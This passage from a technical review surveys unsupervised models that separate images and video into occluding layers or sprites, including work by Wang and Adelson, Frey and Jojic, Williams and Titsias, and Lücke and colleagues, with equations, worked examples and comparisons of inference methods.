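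This cuts the frame into adjoining pieces that don't yet overlap. To turn a piece into a layer, Wang and Adelson undid its motion in every frame so that the object stayed still, then took the median brightness at each point over the frames where that point was visible. A patch of ground behind a tree in one frame is often visible in another, so the layer can be complete even if no single frame shows all of it. They placed layers with more observations in front, since an occluded surface is visible less often. This rule of thumb could fail for a near object that is in shot for only a few frames.

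Wang and Adelson tested the method on 30 frames of a standard video in which the camera moves past a tree, a flower bed and a row of houses. Starting from 75 squares, the procedure converged on four affine motions after about five rounds and produced separate layers for the tree, the flower bed and the houses. They could leave out the tree and show the scene behind it. They could also approximate the whole clip from one still image per layer plus the motions.

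On another video, the method merged a calendar with the wallpaper behind it because their relative motion over two frames was too small to detect. The method also found no layer for a small rotating toy. In the first video, a bit of sky stayed attached to the edge of the tree. These failures are to be expected from a method that relies on motion, because motion provides little evidence about objects that are small, have no texture or move with their surroundings.

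### One template for every position

Wang and Adelson's method works in separate steps, and errors in the estimated velocities carry over into the layers. Frey and Jojic instead began with a generative model of a single moving object. Ghahramani's model, described in the previous section, needed a separate template for a cross in each position, and ordinary clustering has the same problem. *Learning Mixture Models of Images and Inferring Spatial Transformations* (Frey and Jojic, 1999) explains that clustering produces clusters for different positions of a face and different background clutter, when clusters for different poses and expressions would be more useful.

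Their solution, *transformation-invariant clustering*, makes position a latent cause. To generate an image x, the model chooses a cluster c, draws an unshifted image z that varies around the cluster's template μ_c, and applies a transformation T from a fixed list:

x = Tz + noise.

The list might contain every whole-pixel shift, with anything that leaves one side of the frame reappearing on the opposite side. A 320 × 240 pixel image has 76,800 such shifts. The model then needs only one template for a cross, which it learns from every image that contains one.

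If all the noise belongs to z and has variance σ² at each pixel, and all shifts and clusters are equally likely beforehand, then

P(T, c | x) ∝ exp(−‖x − Tμ_c‖² / 2σ²).

With a single cluster, the EM algorithm refits the template by undoing every possible shift of each image, weighting each version by the posterior probability of its shift, and averaging over all images. At first the template is vague, so many shifts have similar weights and the average is blurred. As the template improves, the weights concentrate on the correct shift for each image.

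Comparing a template with an image at 76,800 positions would normally take 76,800² multiplications, or about 5.9 billion. But expanding the square gives

‖x − Tμ‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖μ‖² − 2 x·Tμ,

and only the last term depends on the shift. The fast Fourier transform computes that term for all shifts together, using a few million operations.

The template's position is arbitrary, because moving it five pixels to the right and adjusting every shift by five pixels to the left produces the same images. The definition of identifiability allows this harmless change, and Frey and Jojic re-centred the templates before displaying them.

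Frey and Jojic report several tests in *Transformation-Invariant Clustering Using the EM Algorithm*, a journal version from 2003. One used 230 noisy images from an electron microscope whose circuits shifted each image at random. Four runs from different random starting points found very similar templates, which were sharper than both a plain average of the images and an average taken after aligning each image to the first. In another test, they fitted four clusters to 200 frames of video that cut between two people walking past a cluttered background. The templates showed the two people with little of the clutter. One person had a template for each of two lighting conditions, and the other had one with a jacket and one without.

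They also measured how much the position variable helped. They generated 9 × 9 images of four patterns, each of which could appear in 25 positions, and trained a separate model for each pattern to classify the images. For any amount of training data, one template with a position variable made fewer errors than ordinary mixtures of up to 40 templates, although a mixture with 25 templates per pattern could in principle do as well. The test suited the new model perfectly, since the images of a pattern differed only in position and noise.

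The model's main limitation is that it allows only one object per image. It has to treat everything else, including a second person, as noise.

### Passing messages along rays of light

Frey and Kannan, in *Accumulator networks* (2000), tried to separate several overlapping objects. Their model has a fixed number of layers, each containing one object in one position. For example, four objects, 100 positions and four layers give 400⁴ possible scenes, or about 26 billion.

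They reduced the computation by following a ray of light from the back of the scene to the camera. At each layer, the object's pixel is opaque with some probability. If it is opaque, the ray takes on the object's brightness, and otherwise the ray keeps its own. The ray's brightness after each layer therefore depends only on that layer's object and the ray's previous brightness, so each pixel can be processed one layer at a time.

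Inference is difficult because all the pixels in a layer share the same object. Frey and Kannan used belief propagation, in which neighbouring variables repeatedly exchange messages that summarise the evidence so far. The result is exact if the connections between variables form a tree, but here it is approximate because two objects can influence many of the same pixels, which creates loops.

Frey and Kannan trained the network on 200 labelled images of three faces and a wall, then used it to separate new scenes into layers. In one scene, the first round of messages separated the front layer poorly, but later rounds found the right order for all four objects. The order of two of the faces depended on a small clue, because some dark hair would have been visible if they had been the other way round. When Frey and Kannan added enough noise to hide this clue, the network alternated between the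 two orders from one round to the next. They thought this alternation could be useful, but did not know whether it would happen reliably or reflect the true probabilities.

The training images were labeled, so this experiment tested whether the network could infer the layers of a scene after learning the objects from labels, but not whether a model could discover the objects without them.

### Flexible sprites

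In *Learning Flexible Sprites in Video Layers*, Jojic and Frey (2001) combined position variables with layers and learned the objects without labels. A *sprite* consists of an appearance map and a mask for one object, and the model can move it around the image. Microsoft's patent on the method, *System and method for automatically learning flexible sprites in video layers*, gives the equations in detail.

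With a single sprite in front of a background b, the image is

x = (Tm)(Ts) + (1 − Tm)b + noise,

where s is the sprite's appearance, m is its mask and T shifts both by the same amount. All products are taken pixel by pixel. This is Wang and Adelson's equation with the position written out. With L layers, numbered from the back, it becomes

x = Σₗ (Tₗmₗ)(Tₗsₗ) × (1 − Tₗ₊₁mₗ₊₁) × … × (1 − T_L m_L) + noise.

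A pixel's value is the sum of each layer's masked appearance multiplied by the transparency of every layer in front of it. Suppose a pane of glass with brightness 0.9 and mask 0.2 is in front of an opaque person with brightness 0.3, who is in front of a wall. The glass contributes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the person contributes 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The wall contributes nothing because the person's transparency is zero, so the pixel's value is 0.42.

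Each layer has four latent causes:

- The sprite class c determines which of the learned sprites is in the layer.
- The translation T determines where it is.
- The mask m gives its shape in this frame.
- The appearance s gives its brightness at each pixel, including pixels that something else hides.

The sprites are "flexible" because their mask and appearance can vary from frame to frame. For each class, the model learns a mean and a variance for every pixel of both, so a walking person's legs can have high variance while the torso has low variance. The model treats the pixels as varying independently, so it can represent that a leg is sometimes in a certain place, but not that the whole leg moves together.

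A sprite's motion relative to its background makes it easier to distinguish its mask from its appearance. If the background at a pixel is 0.2 and the observed value is 0.5, the sprite could be opaque with brightness 0.5 or half transparent with brightness 0.8. If the same part of the sprite later passes over a background of 0.6, the observed value would be 0.5 for the opaque sprite and 0.7 for the half-transparent one.

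### Inferring the layers

Exact inference is impossible in practice. Two moving sprites in a 320 × 240 image have 76,800² joint positions, and the model multiplies masks by appearances, so the posterior has no simple form even when the positions are known. The patent uses a variational approximation with a separate factor for each latent cause:

Q = Πₗ q(cₗ) q(Tₗ) q(mₗ) q(sₗ).

The factors for masks and appearances are Gaussian. Those for classes and translations are tables of probabilities.

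To update one layer, the algorithm combines everything in front of it into a foreground f and everything behind it into a background b. If v is the combined transparency of the layers in front, the prediction for a pixel is

f + v[ms + (1 − m)b],

where m and s are now the shifted mask and appearance. The algorithm then updates each factor while holding the others fixed:

- **Translation.** The probability of a shift falls exponentially with its expected squared error. Fourier transforms again handle all the shifts together.
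- **Appearance.** For a visible, opaque pixel, the estimate is an average of the sprite's learned mean and the observed value, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. If the mean is 0.5 with variance 0.04 and the observed value is 0.7 with noise variance 0.01, the estimate is 0.66. For a hidden pixel, the estimate stays at 0.5.
- **Mask.** If the observed value is close to the sprite's brightness, the mask moves towards 1, and if it is close to the background's, the mask moves towards 0. If the sprite and the background are equally bright, the pixel provides no evidence and the estimate stays at the learned mean.
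- **Class.** A sprite class becomes more probable if its learned maps match the layer's current appearance and mask.

After these updates, the M-step refits each sprite by averaging the estimated appearances and masks over all frames, weighted by the probability that the layer contains that sprite. A hidden pixel contributes only the sprite's existing mean to this average, so the colour of whatever covers it does not affect the sprite. The model can therefore learn a complete background from a video in which someone is always standing in front of part of it, as long as each part is visible in some frames.

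Because its factors are separate, Q can be forced to concentrate on one of several equally good explanations, as mean field is on the two-cause pixel. Suppose two people don't overlap in an image, so it doesn't show who is nearer. The exact posterior gives each order a probability of 0.5, but Q must concentrate on one order, because splitting its probability between them would also give some probability to scenes with the same person in both layers.

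### Results and uses

Jojic and Frey report processing 320 × 240 images at one frame per second, so ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second would take five minutes. The user supplies only the video, the number of layers and the number of sprites. For a clip of one person walking through a scene, the patent suggests two layers and two sprites, one of which is the background. It also describes choosing these numbers automatically by adding a sprite or layer and keeping it if this improves the likelihood bound combined with a prior that discourages very large numbers.

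In one of the patent's examples, the model learned three sprites from a video of two people, one for each person and one for the background. Jojic and Frey demonstrated that such a decomposition can be used to summarise a video by its sprites, stabilise a video on an object that the user clicks on, or remove the clicked object by recomposing each frame without its layer. The model has already estimated the pixels behind the object, although it has no evidence about regions that no frame shows.

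These uses test the decomposition in practice, because a bad mask would leave fragments of the object behind. But they don't show how often learning succeeds on other videos, or whether it scales to crowded scenes. Researchers usually learned two or three objects per video with this kind of model.

### What the designers built in

The causes in a flexible sprite model are easy to interpret largely because Jojic and Frey decided what most of them would mean. The variable T represents position because the equation uses it to shift the mask and the appearance together. The model does not have to learn that objects have positions, and nobody has to inspect it after training to find out which variable represents them. Ghahramani, by contrast, had to look at the templates in his experiment with crosses and squares to see what each quantizer had learned. The sprite model still has to learn how many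 of the pixels belong to each object, what the object looks like and where it is in each frame.

*Learning Sprites* (2007), a lecture on this line of work, presents knowledge about the allowable transformations as an important way to adapt clustering to vision. That knowledge comes with assumptions about the world:

| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| The list of transformations covers how objects move | A person walks towards the camera, but the list contains only shifts |
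| Objects are flat and lie in separate layers | Two people hug, so each is partly in front of the other |
| An object keeps roughly the same appearance | A person turns round |

In the last case, the model might learn separate sprites for the front and back of the person, much as transformation-invariant clustering learned separate templates with and without a jacket. Each sprite would still be easy to interpret, but nothing in the model would connect them as views of one person. A sprite can also represent more than one object. If a woman carries a bag throughout a video, one sprite can represent both, and the video gives little evidence for separating them.

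Researchers later relaxed some of these assumptions. *Generative Affine Localisation and Tracking* (Winn and Blake, 2004) extended the model to affine transformations, and *Deformable Sprites for Unsupervised Video Decomposition* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) allowed sprites to bend. But in a model that searches a fixed list, adding 36 rotations and ten sizes to the 76,800 shifts would give each layer about 28 million possible poses. Even the original search was slow enough that Allan, Titsias and Williams set out to reduce or eliminate it in *Fast Learning of Sprites using Invariant Features*.

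## Two ways round the search over all combinations, 2002 to 2005

Allan, Titsias and Williams wanted to avoid searching, for each image, all Jᴸ combinations of positions for L objects that can each be in any of J places. A 118 × 248 image has 29,264 one-pixel shifts, so two objects have 29,264² joint placements, or about 860 million. Searching for one object and then the other covers only 2 × 29,264 = 58,528 placements. For three objects, the joint search covers about 25 trillion placements and the separate searches cover 87,792.

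The difficulty is explaining away, meaning that the best position for one person depends on which pixels the other person already accounts for. Williams and Titsias dealt with this by learning one object at a time and treating the others as noise. Frey and Jojic kept every cause in the model, approximated the posterior, and tested how much the choice of approximation affects what the model learns.

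### Treating undiscovered objects as noise

Williams and Titsias (2003), in *Greedy Learning of Multiple Objects in Images using Robust Statistics*, used a model much like flexible sprites, except that each value in a mask is a probability. If the shifted object has mask m and appearance s at some pixel, and the background there is b, then the pixel's value x has the distribution

p(x) = m N(x; s, σ²) + (1 − m) N(x; b, σ_b²),

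where N(x; s, σ²) is the density at x of a Gaussian with mean s and variance σ². Suppose m is 0.5, the object's brightness is 0.9 and the background's is 0.1. Jojic and Frey's equation blends the two and predicts a value of 0.5. The mixture predicts a value near 0.9 or a value near 0.1, with equal probability. This rules out transparent objects such as panes of glass, but it makes the sprites easier to refit. Williams and Titsias, in *Learning about Multiple Objects in Images*, an earlier account of the method from 2002, point out that their M-step is exact, whereas Jojic and Frey's only moves the parameters in the right direction.

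So far the model has room for one object. If a second person walks through the scene, neither the object nor the background predicts that person's pixels, and a Gaussian penalises large errors very heavily. Williams and Titsias therefore replaced each Gaussian with

0.9 N(x; s, σ²) + 0.1 U(x),

where U is a uniform distribution over the range of pixel values. The 0.9 is the assumed fraction of the time that nothing else covers the pixel, and they set it by hand.

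To see the effect, suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.05, and the prediction is wrong by 0.3 because someone is in the way. The Gaussian alone gives a log density of −15.9. With the uniform term it is −2.3, and it can't fall any further however large the error is. The model can also calculate the probability that a pixel really shows the object it is supposed to show:

r = 0.9 N(x; s, σ²) / [0.9 N(x; s, σ²) + 0.1 U(x)].

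This is about 0.99 for a perfect match and about one in a million for an error of 0.3.

When the algorithm refits the background or an object, it weights each pixel in proportion to r. Suppose a wall has brightness 0.8, and a person with brightness 0.3 covers one part of it in 10 of 44 frames. The plain average for that part is 0.69, which matches neither the wall nor the person. The algorithm starts near this value with a large variance to avoid excluding pixels too early. As the variance shrinks, the 10 frames lose their influence and the estimate moves to 0.8. This could fail where something covers the wall in most frames, because the wall would then be the outlier.

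### The greedy order

With the uniform term in place, the algorithm can learn the scene in stages:

1. Learn the background alone, leaving the uniform term to account for all the objects.
2. Learn one object in front of that background, searching over all J of its placements in each image.
3. Find that object's visible pixels in every image and largely remove them from consideration.
4. Learn the next object from the pixels that remain, and continue until there are L objects.

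If the camera moves, the background is a panorama larger than the frame, and its placement in each frame is the window that the frame shows. A 70 × 140 frame would fit into a 90 × 200 panorama in 21 × 61 = 1,281 ways. Once the algorithm has learned the panorama, it fixes the most probable window for each frame, so the search for the first object doesn't have to consider every combination of background window and object placement. Williams and Titsias found that fixing a placement after learning loses little, because the best one usually has a probability of almost 1.

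To remove an object, the algorithm gives each pixel a weight, which starts at 1, and multiplies it by 1 − mr. If m is 0.95 and the pixel matches the object's appearance, so that r is 0.99, the weight falls to 0.06. If the pixel lies inside the mask but another person is standing in front, r is close to zero and the weight stays close to 1, so the pixel is still available when the algorithm learns that person. For each new object, the algorithm maximises the weighted sum of the pixels' log densities. Williams and Titsias show that this sum is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the model with all the objects found so far, which gives the removal step some theoretical justification.

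They compare their procedure to computing principal components by finding the strongest component, subtracting its contribution and looking for the next. Matching-pursuit autoencoders, a later kind of sparse autoencoder, also choose and subtract one direction at a time. A sequential method is more natural for occlusion than for addition, because an opaque object accounts for the whole value of every pixel where it is visible. When causes add, several might each contribute part of a pixel's value, so an error in the first estimate leaves an error in the remainder.

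Williams and Titsias also tried removing the pixels that match the background, but this worked less well. Some of an object's pixels have nearly the same value as the background behind them, so the algorithm removed them by mistake. This happened often, because every object covers part of the background in every image, and it left some objects with noisy appearances. Removing a learned object's pixels removes fewer of the other objects' pixels by mistake, because two objects overlap in only some images and usually only partly.

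The algorithm doesn't have to find the nearest object first. If an undiscovered object hides part of the current one, the uniform term accounts for the hidden pixels. The algorithm also avoids searching over depth orders in each image, of which there are L! for L objects, or 120 for five. The order can be worked out afterwards.

### What the greedy method found

In 2002, Williams and Titsias tried a simpler plan: running the one-object model many times from random starting points, in the hope of finding a different object each time. This took many runs and sometimes missed objects altogether. On a set of images with two objects, one of which was a CD, nine runs out of ten found the CD. Removing each object after learning it makes the algorithm search for something else.

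Their 2003 account describes five experiments. In four of them the greedy method found every object:

| Images | Size in pixels | Scene |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 118 × 248 | Two people walking independently, fixed background |
| 36 | 70 × 140 | Two people, moving camera, some motion blur |
| 80 | 66 × 88 | Five objects with heavy occlusion, fixed background |
| 67 | 66 × 88 | Two objects, each image with one of three backgrounds |

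In the five-object set, each object has 5,808 possible placements, so there are about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ joint placements per image, but learning the objects one at a time involves only 29,040. The last two sets were not videos, so a method that starts from estimated velocities, like Wang and Adelson's, could not have used them. The algorithm needed only one or two runs to produce good results. Williams and Titsias presented these results as pictures of the learned masks and appearances, and did not measure how many pixels were wrong.

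The first set is a video that Jojic and Frey had used, showing Frey in a striped shirt and Jojic in a lighter one. The removal step goes wrong when the algorithm finds Jojic first and Frey then walks in front of him. The algorithm assigns the white stripes of Frey's shirt to Jojic, because they match the white of Jojic's shirt. In many frames the two people don't overlap, so the algorithm can still learn the stripes from those. If Frey had been in front of Jojic throughout, the stripes might have been missing from Frey's sprite.

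The procedure affected which person the algorithm found first. The 2002 version, which didn't learn the background separately beforehand, usually found Jojic first, even though Frey was in front of him. The 2003 version usually found Frey first. Both versions eventually found both people, so the order made little difference on this video.

In the remaining experiment, the two people walked together, a constant distance apart, and the algorithm learned a single object whose mask contained both of them. Their motion provides no evidence for separating them, as with the woman who always carries her bag, so this isn't a failure of the search. Williams and Titsias thought the result sensible, and compared it to learning that eyes come in pairs. They added that someone who wanted two objects could split the mask into its unconnected pieces. This wouldn't work if the people were holding hands, and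 it relies on an assumption that is not in the model, that an object is in one piece.

The method has other limits. The user has to supply the number of objects, and the algorithm stops when it has found that many. The model also assumes that every object appears in every image. When the background changed between images, Williams and Titsias gave each background pixel a Gaussian with a large variance instead of learning a background. This worked for the set in the table, but in some other experiments with only a few backgrounds, the learned objects included structure from the backgrounds. They suggested that more varied backgrounds would help, which seems likely, because a wall that appears in a third of the images is a regular pattern that the model can represent only as part of an object.

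### Following objects through a video

The greedy method still searches every placement of one object in every image. Titsias and Williams, in *Sequential Learning of Layered Models from Video*, reduced this search by using the fact that objects move only a little between frames. For the video of Frey and Jojic, they considered only a 15 × 15 window of shifts around each object's previous position, which is 225 shifts per frame instead of 29,264.

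Tracking an object normally requires knowing what it looks like, which the algorithm has yet to learn. Titsias and Williams therefore estimated each object's appearance and position together. For the background, the algorithm takes the first frame as its initial estimate, finds the shift that best aligns the next frame with it, and updates the estimate from all the frames so far. Anything that moves relative to the background gradually blurs away. For a foreground object, the mask starts at half strength over everything that isn't background. As the algorithm follows one set of pixels from frame to frame, any other objects fade from the mask until it covers only one. The algorithm tends to find larger objects first because they contribute more pixels to the match.

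They also gave each object several views, each with its own appearance and mask, so that a person who turns round can still be treated as one object. With L objects, a moving background and V views per object, exact inference would involve Jᴸ⁺¹ × Vᴸ × L! combinations for each frame. The algorithm instead tracks an object first, uses the result to align the frames so that the object stays still, and then sorts the frames into views. Finally, it tries the possible depth orders in each frame and refits all the objects together. On Frey and Jojic's video, this last step removed faint traces of one person from the other's mask.

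| Video | Frames | What the algorithm learned | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Jojic | 44 | Two people, one view each | 3 minutes |
| Moving upper body | 79 | Head and torso, and two arms | About 1 hour |
| Man walking | 85 | One person in six views | 5 minutes |
| Van | 46 | One van in three views | 6 hours |

The times are for a 3 GHz Pentium. The van took so long because the search included scaling and rotation as well as shifts, which gave 28,125 possibilities for each frame even within the small window. Its masks were also rather noisy, which Titsias and Williams attributed to the model treating neighbouring pixels as unrelated. The user still had to choose the number of objects and the number of views for each.

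The algorithm combined the two people walking together into one object, but divided the person in the upper-body video into three. In both cases, an "object" is a set of pixels that move together. To tell whether a learned object is part of something larger, Titsias and Williams suggested checking how strongly its movements depend on those of the other objects, but left this for future work. An arm's position depends on the torso's, for example, while two strangers' positions usually have little to do with each other.

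Jojic and Frey's variational approach also updates one layer at a time, so a sweep over two objects in the 118 × 248 video considers the same 58,528 placements as before. Titsias and Williams objected that each sweep is slow when objects rotate, because J can then reach hundreds of thousands, and that learning everything at once can lead to bad local optima, for instance by confusing the views of one object with those of another.

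The objection about speed is hard to assess because the computers and software differed, and Titsias and Williams didn't run the two methods side by side. Their method took three minutes for 44 frames, or about four seconds per frame, while Jojic and Frey reported one second per frame on larger images. Frey and Jojic's comparison gives better evidence on local optima, although it uses a simpler model.

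### One occlusion model, several kinds of inference

Frey and Jojic composed 300 test images from five faces and seven backgrounds. Each face always appears in the same place, though different faces appear in different places. Position is therefore not a hidden variable, and J counts only the pictures in the model's library, not their possible positions. The library has room for 14 pictures, so exact inference has to consider only 14² = 196 pairs per image, and Frey and Jojic could use it as a standard for judging the approximations.

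If x stands for the image, f for the foreground picture and b for the background picture, the exact posterior is

P(f, b | x) ∝ P(f) P(b) × Π [m_f N(x; s_f, σ_f²) + (1 − m_f) N(x; s_b, σ_b²)],

where the product runs over the K pixels. Each bracket is the same mixture that Williams and Titsias used. Mean field keeps one list of probabilities for the foreground and another for the background, which cuts the cost from J²K steps to JK and makes it 14 times cheaper here. With 29,264 placements for each layer instead of 14 pictures, the saving would be a factor of 29,264.

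The methods differ in how they decide whether a pixel belongs to the foreground when the foreground picture is still uncertain. Suppose two foreground pictures are equally probable. The evidence that the pixel is foreground is 8 under one picture and 0.002 under the other, and the evidence that it is background is 1 under both.

- Exact inference keeps the two pictures separate. The pixel has an 89% chance of being foreground if the first picture is right, and a 0.2% chance if the second is.
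- Mean field takes the geometric average of the evidence, √(8 × 0.002) = 0.13, which gives an 11% chance.
- Belief propagation takes the arithmetic average, 4.0, which gives an 80% chance.
- Iterated conditional modes (ICM) takes whichever picture currently looks best and makes a yes-or-no decision about the pixel.
- Gibbs sampling also works with one picture at a time, but it draws the picture and the decision at random according to their probabilities.

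Frey and Jojic explain that the geometric average favours what all the candidates support, while the arithmetic average favours what at least one supports. Belief propagation also averages with a different set of probabilities at each pixel, whereas mean field uses the same set for all pixels.

### Same images, different layers

Frey and Jojic kept the starting conditions and the order of updates as similar as they could for all the methods:

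| Method | Steps per pixel to update the masks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact EM | J² = 196 | All the pictures, with the layers right except in 12 images |
| Mean field | J = 14 | All the pictures, but confused layers |
| Belief propagation | J = 14 | Similar confusion of layers |
| Gibbs sampling | 1 | Better free energy than ICM, worse than exact EM or mean field |
| ICM | 1 | Some pictures missing |

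The confusion of layers is clearest in whether each learned picture served as a foreground, a background or both. With exact EM, 12 of the 14 pictures served in only one role, one served in both and one went unused. With mean field, all 14 served in both roles. The two methods used the same model and images, and both found the faces and the backgrounds, but they differed in which they placed in front. The approximation used for inference can therefore change which causes a model learns, as well as how accurately it learns them.

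The model allows this confusion because both layers choose from the same library. In a single image, a face in front of a room looks the same as a room with a face-shaped hole in front of that face. Over many images the correct order fits better, because a face needs the same mask every time, whereas the room would need a hole in a different place for each face. If the room were in front of five equally common faces that don't overlap, each face's region would be a hole in a fifth of the images that use the room. The best mask value there would be 0.8, and the uncertainty would lower the log-likelihood by about 0.5 nats per pixel (a nat is 1.44 bits), or 500 nats for a face of 1,000 pixels. The masks that mean field learned contained faint outlines of faces, with values between 0 and 1, and these reduced the likelihood.

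So the data contained evidence for the right layers, and exact EM used it. Mean field could also have represented the right answer. When Frey and Jojic fitted a mean-field posterior at each round of exact EM, its free energy matched the true negative log-likelihood by the fifth round. The difficulty seems to arise earlier, while the pictures are still vague and both arrangements look plausible. Exact inference can give each a probability of one half, but mean field has to choose one arrangement for each image, as it does for two people who don't overlap. Sometimes it chooses the wrong one, and the M-step then fits the masks to that arrangement.

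Belief propagation went wrong in the same way in its first round. In one of the images that Frey and Jojic followed closely, it had by then identified roughly the right pictures but put the face behind the background. Two later rounds of exact EM corrected such swaps and filled in the holes in the masks, and this also worked after mean field. This suggests a practical compromise of using a method that needs less computation for most of the learning and a few rounds of exact EM at the end. However, the compromise requires a model for which exact inference is possible, and with two freely moving objects it generally isn't.

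A round of Gibbs sampling takes the same amount of computation as a round of ICM, but Gibbs sampling reached a much better free energy just by drawing the values at random. Taking account of uncertainty therefore needn't require much more computation. ICM is the greediest of Frey and Jojic's methods. The algorithm of Williams and Titsias is greedy in a different sense, because it settles one object before moving to the next. While learning an object, it weights every placement by its probability, and it fixes the placement only afterwards. It also can't swap the background with an object, as mean field did, because the background is learned in its own stage and fills the whole frame.

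Exact EM got the 12 images wrong because of one of the two spare pictures that Frey and Jojic had added to the library to help the search. The other spare went unused, but this one became a second copy of one of the faces. In the 12 images that combined this face with one particular background, the model used the copy as the background and put the real background in front of it, with a hole. Frey and Jojic concluded that without the copy, the model would have used the original face correctly as a foreground. They also warned that with too many spares, a model tends to learn particular combinations of a face and a background as single pictures. Someone who doesn't know the true number of causes therefore has no obvious way to choose the right number of spares.

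This is a single study of small artificial images. Frey and Jojic said they could have tuned each method to do better, and wanted to show how the methods behave, not to rank them. They report the same results in the 2005 journal version, without adding another data set. The study shows that inference can change the learned causes, but not how often this happens with other models.

Frey and Jojic also proposed a remedy for the swapped layers that needs less computation. It would add a hidden switch to the model that exchanges the foreground and background pictures, and let the approximate posterior assign probability to both settings of the switch. This would double the computation for mean field, to about 28 steps per pixel, which is still a seventh of what exact inference needs. The switch addresses only this confusion, and they could design it because they had composed the images themselves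 and knew which layer belonged in front.

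## Components that compete for each pixel, 2002 to 2015

Sprite models handled occlusion correctly, but researchers usually learned only two or three objects with them. Sparse coding and its relatives could learn dozens of causes from unrelated images, but they added the causes together. From 2002, several groups tried to combine the two approaches by keeping a longer list of possible causes and letting only one determine each pixel's value.

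### Giving each pixel an owner

*Multiple Cause Vector Quantization* (Ross and Zemel, 2002) modifies the cooperative vector quantizer, in which several quantizers each pick a template and the model adds the templates together. The new model keeps the quantizers but assigns each pixel to one of them, and only that quantizer's template affects the pixel. The result is like a police sketch assembled from one list of noses, another of mouths and so on.

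Suppose pixel d belongs to quantizer k with probability g_dk. For each image, the algorithm computes the probability that quantizer k uses template j:

m_kj ∝ exp(−Σ_d g_dk ε_dkj), where ε_dkj = log σ_dkj + (x_d − μ_dkj)² / 2σ²_dkj.

Here μ and σ are the template's mean and standard deviation at that pixel, so ε measures how badly the template predicts it. A pixel influences a quantizer's choice of template only to the extent that it belongs to that quantizer. The algorithm then refits the templates and shifts each pixel's membership towards the quantizer that predicts it best over all the training images. Membership starts out uncertain and becomes more definite during training.

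Assigning each pixel to only one quantizer removes the ambiguity that templates have in Ghahramani's model, because no other quantizer can cancel a change to the template at that pixel.

Ross and Zemel first used 11 × 11 images of a box, a triangle and a cross, whose horizontal positions were fixed and whose vertical positions varied independently. With three quantizers of five templates each, the model learned one shape per quantizer from 100 images. None of the training images had all three shapes near the top, but the model could still reconstruct a new image that did. They also trained six quantizers of 12 templates each on 2,000 images of faces, each 19 × 19 pixels. These 72 templates can produce 12⁶ faces, or about three million. A part could include pixels that weren't adjacent, such as the two eyes, if their appearances were correlated.

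They compared the reconstruction errors of several methods on new images, giving each method about the same total number of bits for the model and the codes. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1:

| Method | Error on shapes | Error on faces |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple cause vector quantization | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Principal components analysis | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Non-negative matrix factorization | 0.35 | 0.20 |
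| A single vector quantizer | 0.49 | 0.28 |

On faces, principal components analysis had about half the error of the new model, although each principal component is a template for the whole face rather than for one part. Perhaps the parts of a face aren't fully independent, since a change of lighting affects all of them.

The main restriction is that each pixel belongs to the same component in every image. This works for faces that are already aligned. It also suits data such as film ratings, which Ross and Zemel tried, because a given input always refers to the same film. But if a cup is in front of a book in one image and behind it in the next, the pixels where they overlap have to switch from one component to the other.

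### The strongest cause wins

Lücke and Sahani let the owner change from image to image. In their model, *maximal causes analysis*, each cause h is either present or absent and has a template of non-negative weights W_h. The expected value of a pixel is the largest weight at that pixel among the causes that are present. To refit the templates, the algorithm uses

W_hd = Σₙ aₙ yₙ / Σₙ aₙ,

where yₙ is the value of pixel d in image n and aₙ is the posterior probability that cause h determined it. Suppose a pixel has the values 9, 10 and 11 in three images, and the probabilities are 1, 1 and 0.5. The new weight is (9 + 10 + 5.5)/2.5 = 9.8. Images in which another cause determined the pixel have no effect on the weight.

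Exact inference for H causes involves 2ᴴ combinations. Lücke and Sahani found that a mean-field approximation would help little, because the expected maximum doesn't simplify even when one treats the causes as independent. They instead assumed that a few causes explain each image, and ignored combinations of more than three. This leaves 176 of 1,024 combinations for ten causes (1 + 10 + 45 + 120), and 166,751 of about 10³⁰ for 100 causes.

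They tested the model on a common version of the bars test, which has ten bars on a 5 × 5 grid, each present with probability 0.2, and 500 training images. A run succeeds if every bar gets its own cause. The main version succeeded in 81 of 100 runs without noise. A restricted version, which fixes the total weight of each template and the probability of each cause, succeeded in 96. In one common failure, two templates represented the same bar and a third merged two bars, much like the duplicated and blurred pictures that Frey and Jojic described.

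*The Maximal Causes of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* applied the maximum rule to patches of natural images, with hundreds of pixels and causes, and the learned templates were edge filters. Olshausen and Field had already obtained edges with a sum instead of a maximum, so learning edges from photographs is weak evidence for either rule.

### Adding a depth order

The maximum rule gives the wrong result when overlapping objects have different colours. Suppose a red bar, with RGB values (1, 0, 0), crosses a green bar, with values (0, 1, 0). Taking the maximum of each value gives (1, 1, 0), which is yellow, but in a real scene the crossing has the colour of the nearer bar.

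*Occlusive Components Analysis* (Lücke, Turner and colleagues, 2009) uses a model with a hidden depth order. Each object has a mask and a single colour. To generate an image, the model samples independently whether each object is present, puts the present objects in a random depth order, and gives each pixel the colour of the nearest object that covers it. If masks have values between 0 and 1, each pixel shows the object with the largest product of nearness and mask value at that pixel. Nearness runs from 1 for the farthest object to 2 for the nearest, so a near object with a mask value of 0.4 scores 0.8 and is hidden by a far object with a full mask, which scores 1.

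They contrasted this with sprite models, which they described as keeping each object at the same depth in every image, although Titsias and Williams had tried varying the depth order between frames. But the new model could learn from unrelated still images that each contained different objects.

The depth order makes exact inference much more expensive. Four objects have 16 possible combinations, but 65 if one counts the orders separately. Ten objects have 9,864,101, and 30 have about 7 × 10³². Henniges, Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Occlusive Components Analysis*, dealt with this by selecting a few candidates for each image:

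1. Compare the image with the picture that each object would produce on its own, and score the object by the squared error.
2. Keep the five objects with the lowest error.
3. List every combination of up to three of these five, in every possible depth order. Add each of the remaining objects on its own.
4. Compute the exact joint probability of the image and each item on the list, divide by the total, and treat everything else as impossible.

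With a dictionary of ten objects, the list has 1 + 5 + 20 + 60 + 5 = 91 items. With 30 objects it has 111, because each additional object adds only one item.

Unlike mean field, this *truncated inference* keeps the dependencies between causes, but it ignores most of their combinations. If an image doesn't show which of two bars is nearer, both orders stay on the list with equal probability. The first step is risky because an object that is almost completely hidden can have a larger error than one that is absent, and the algorithm would then consider the hidden object only on its own.

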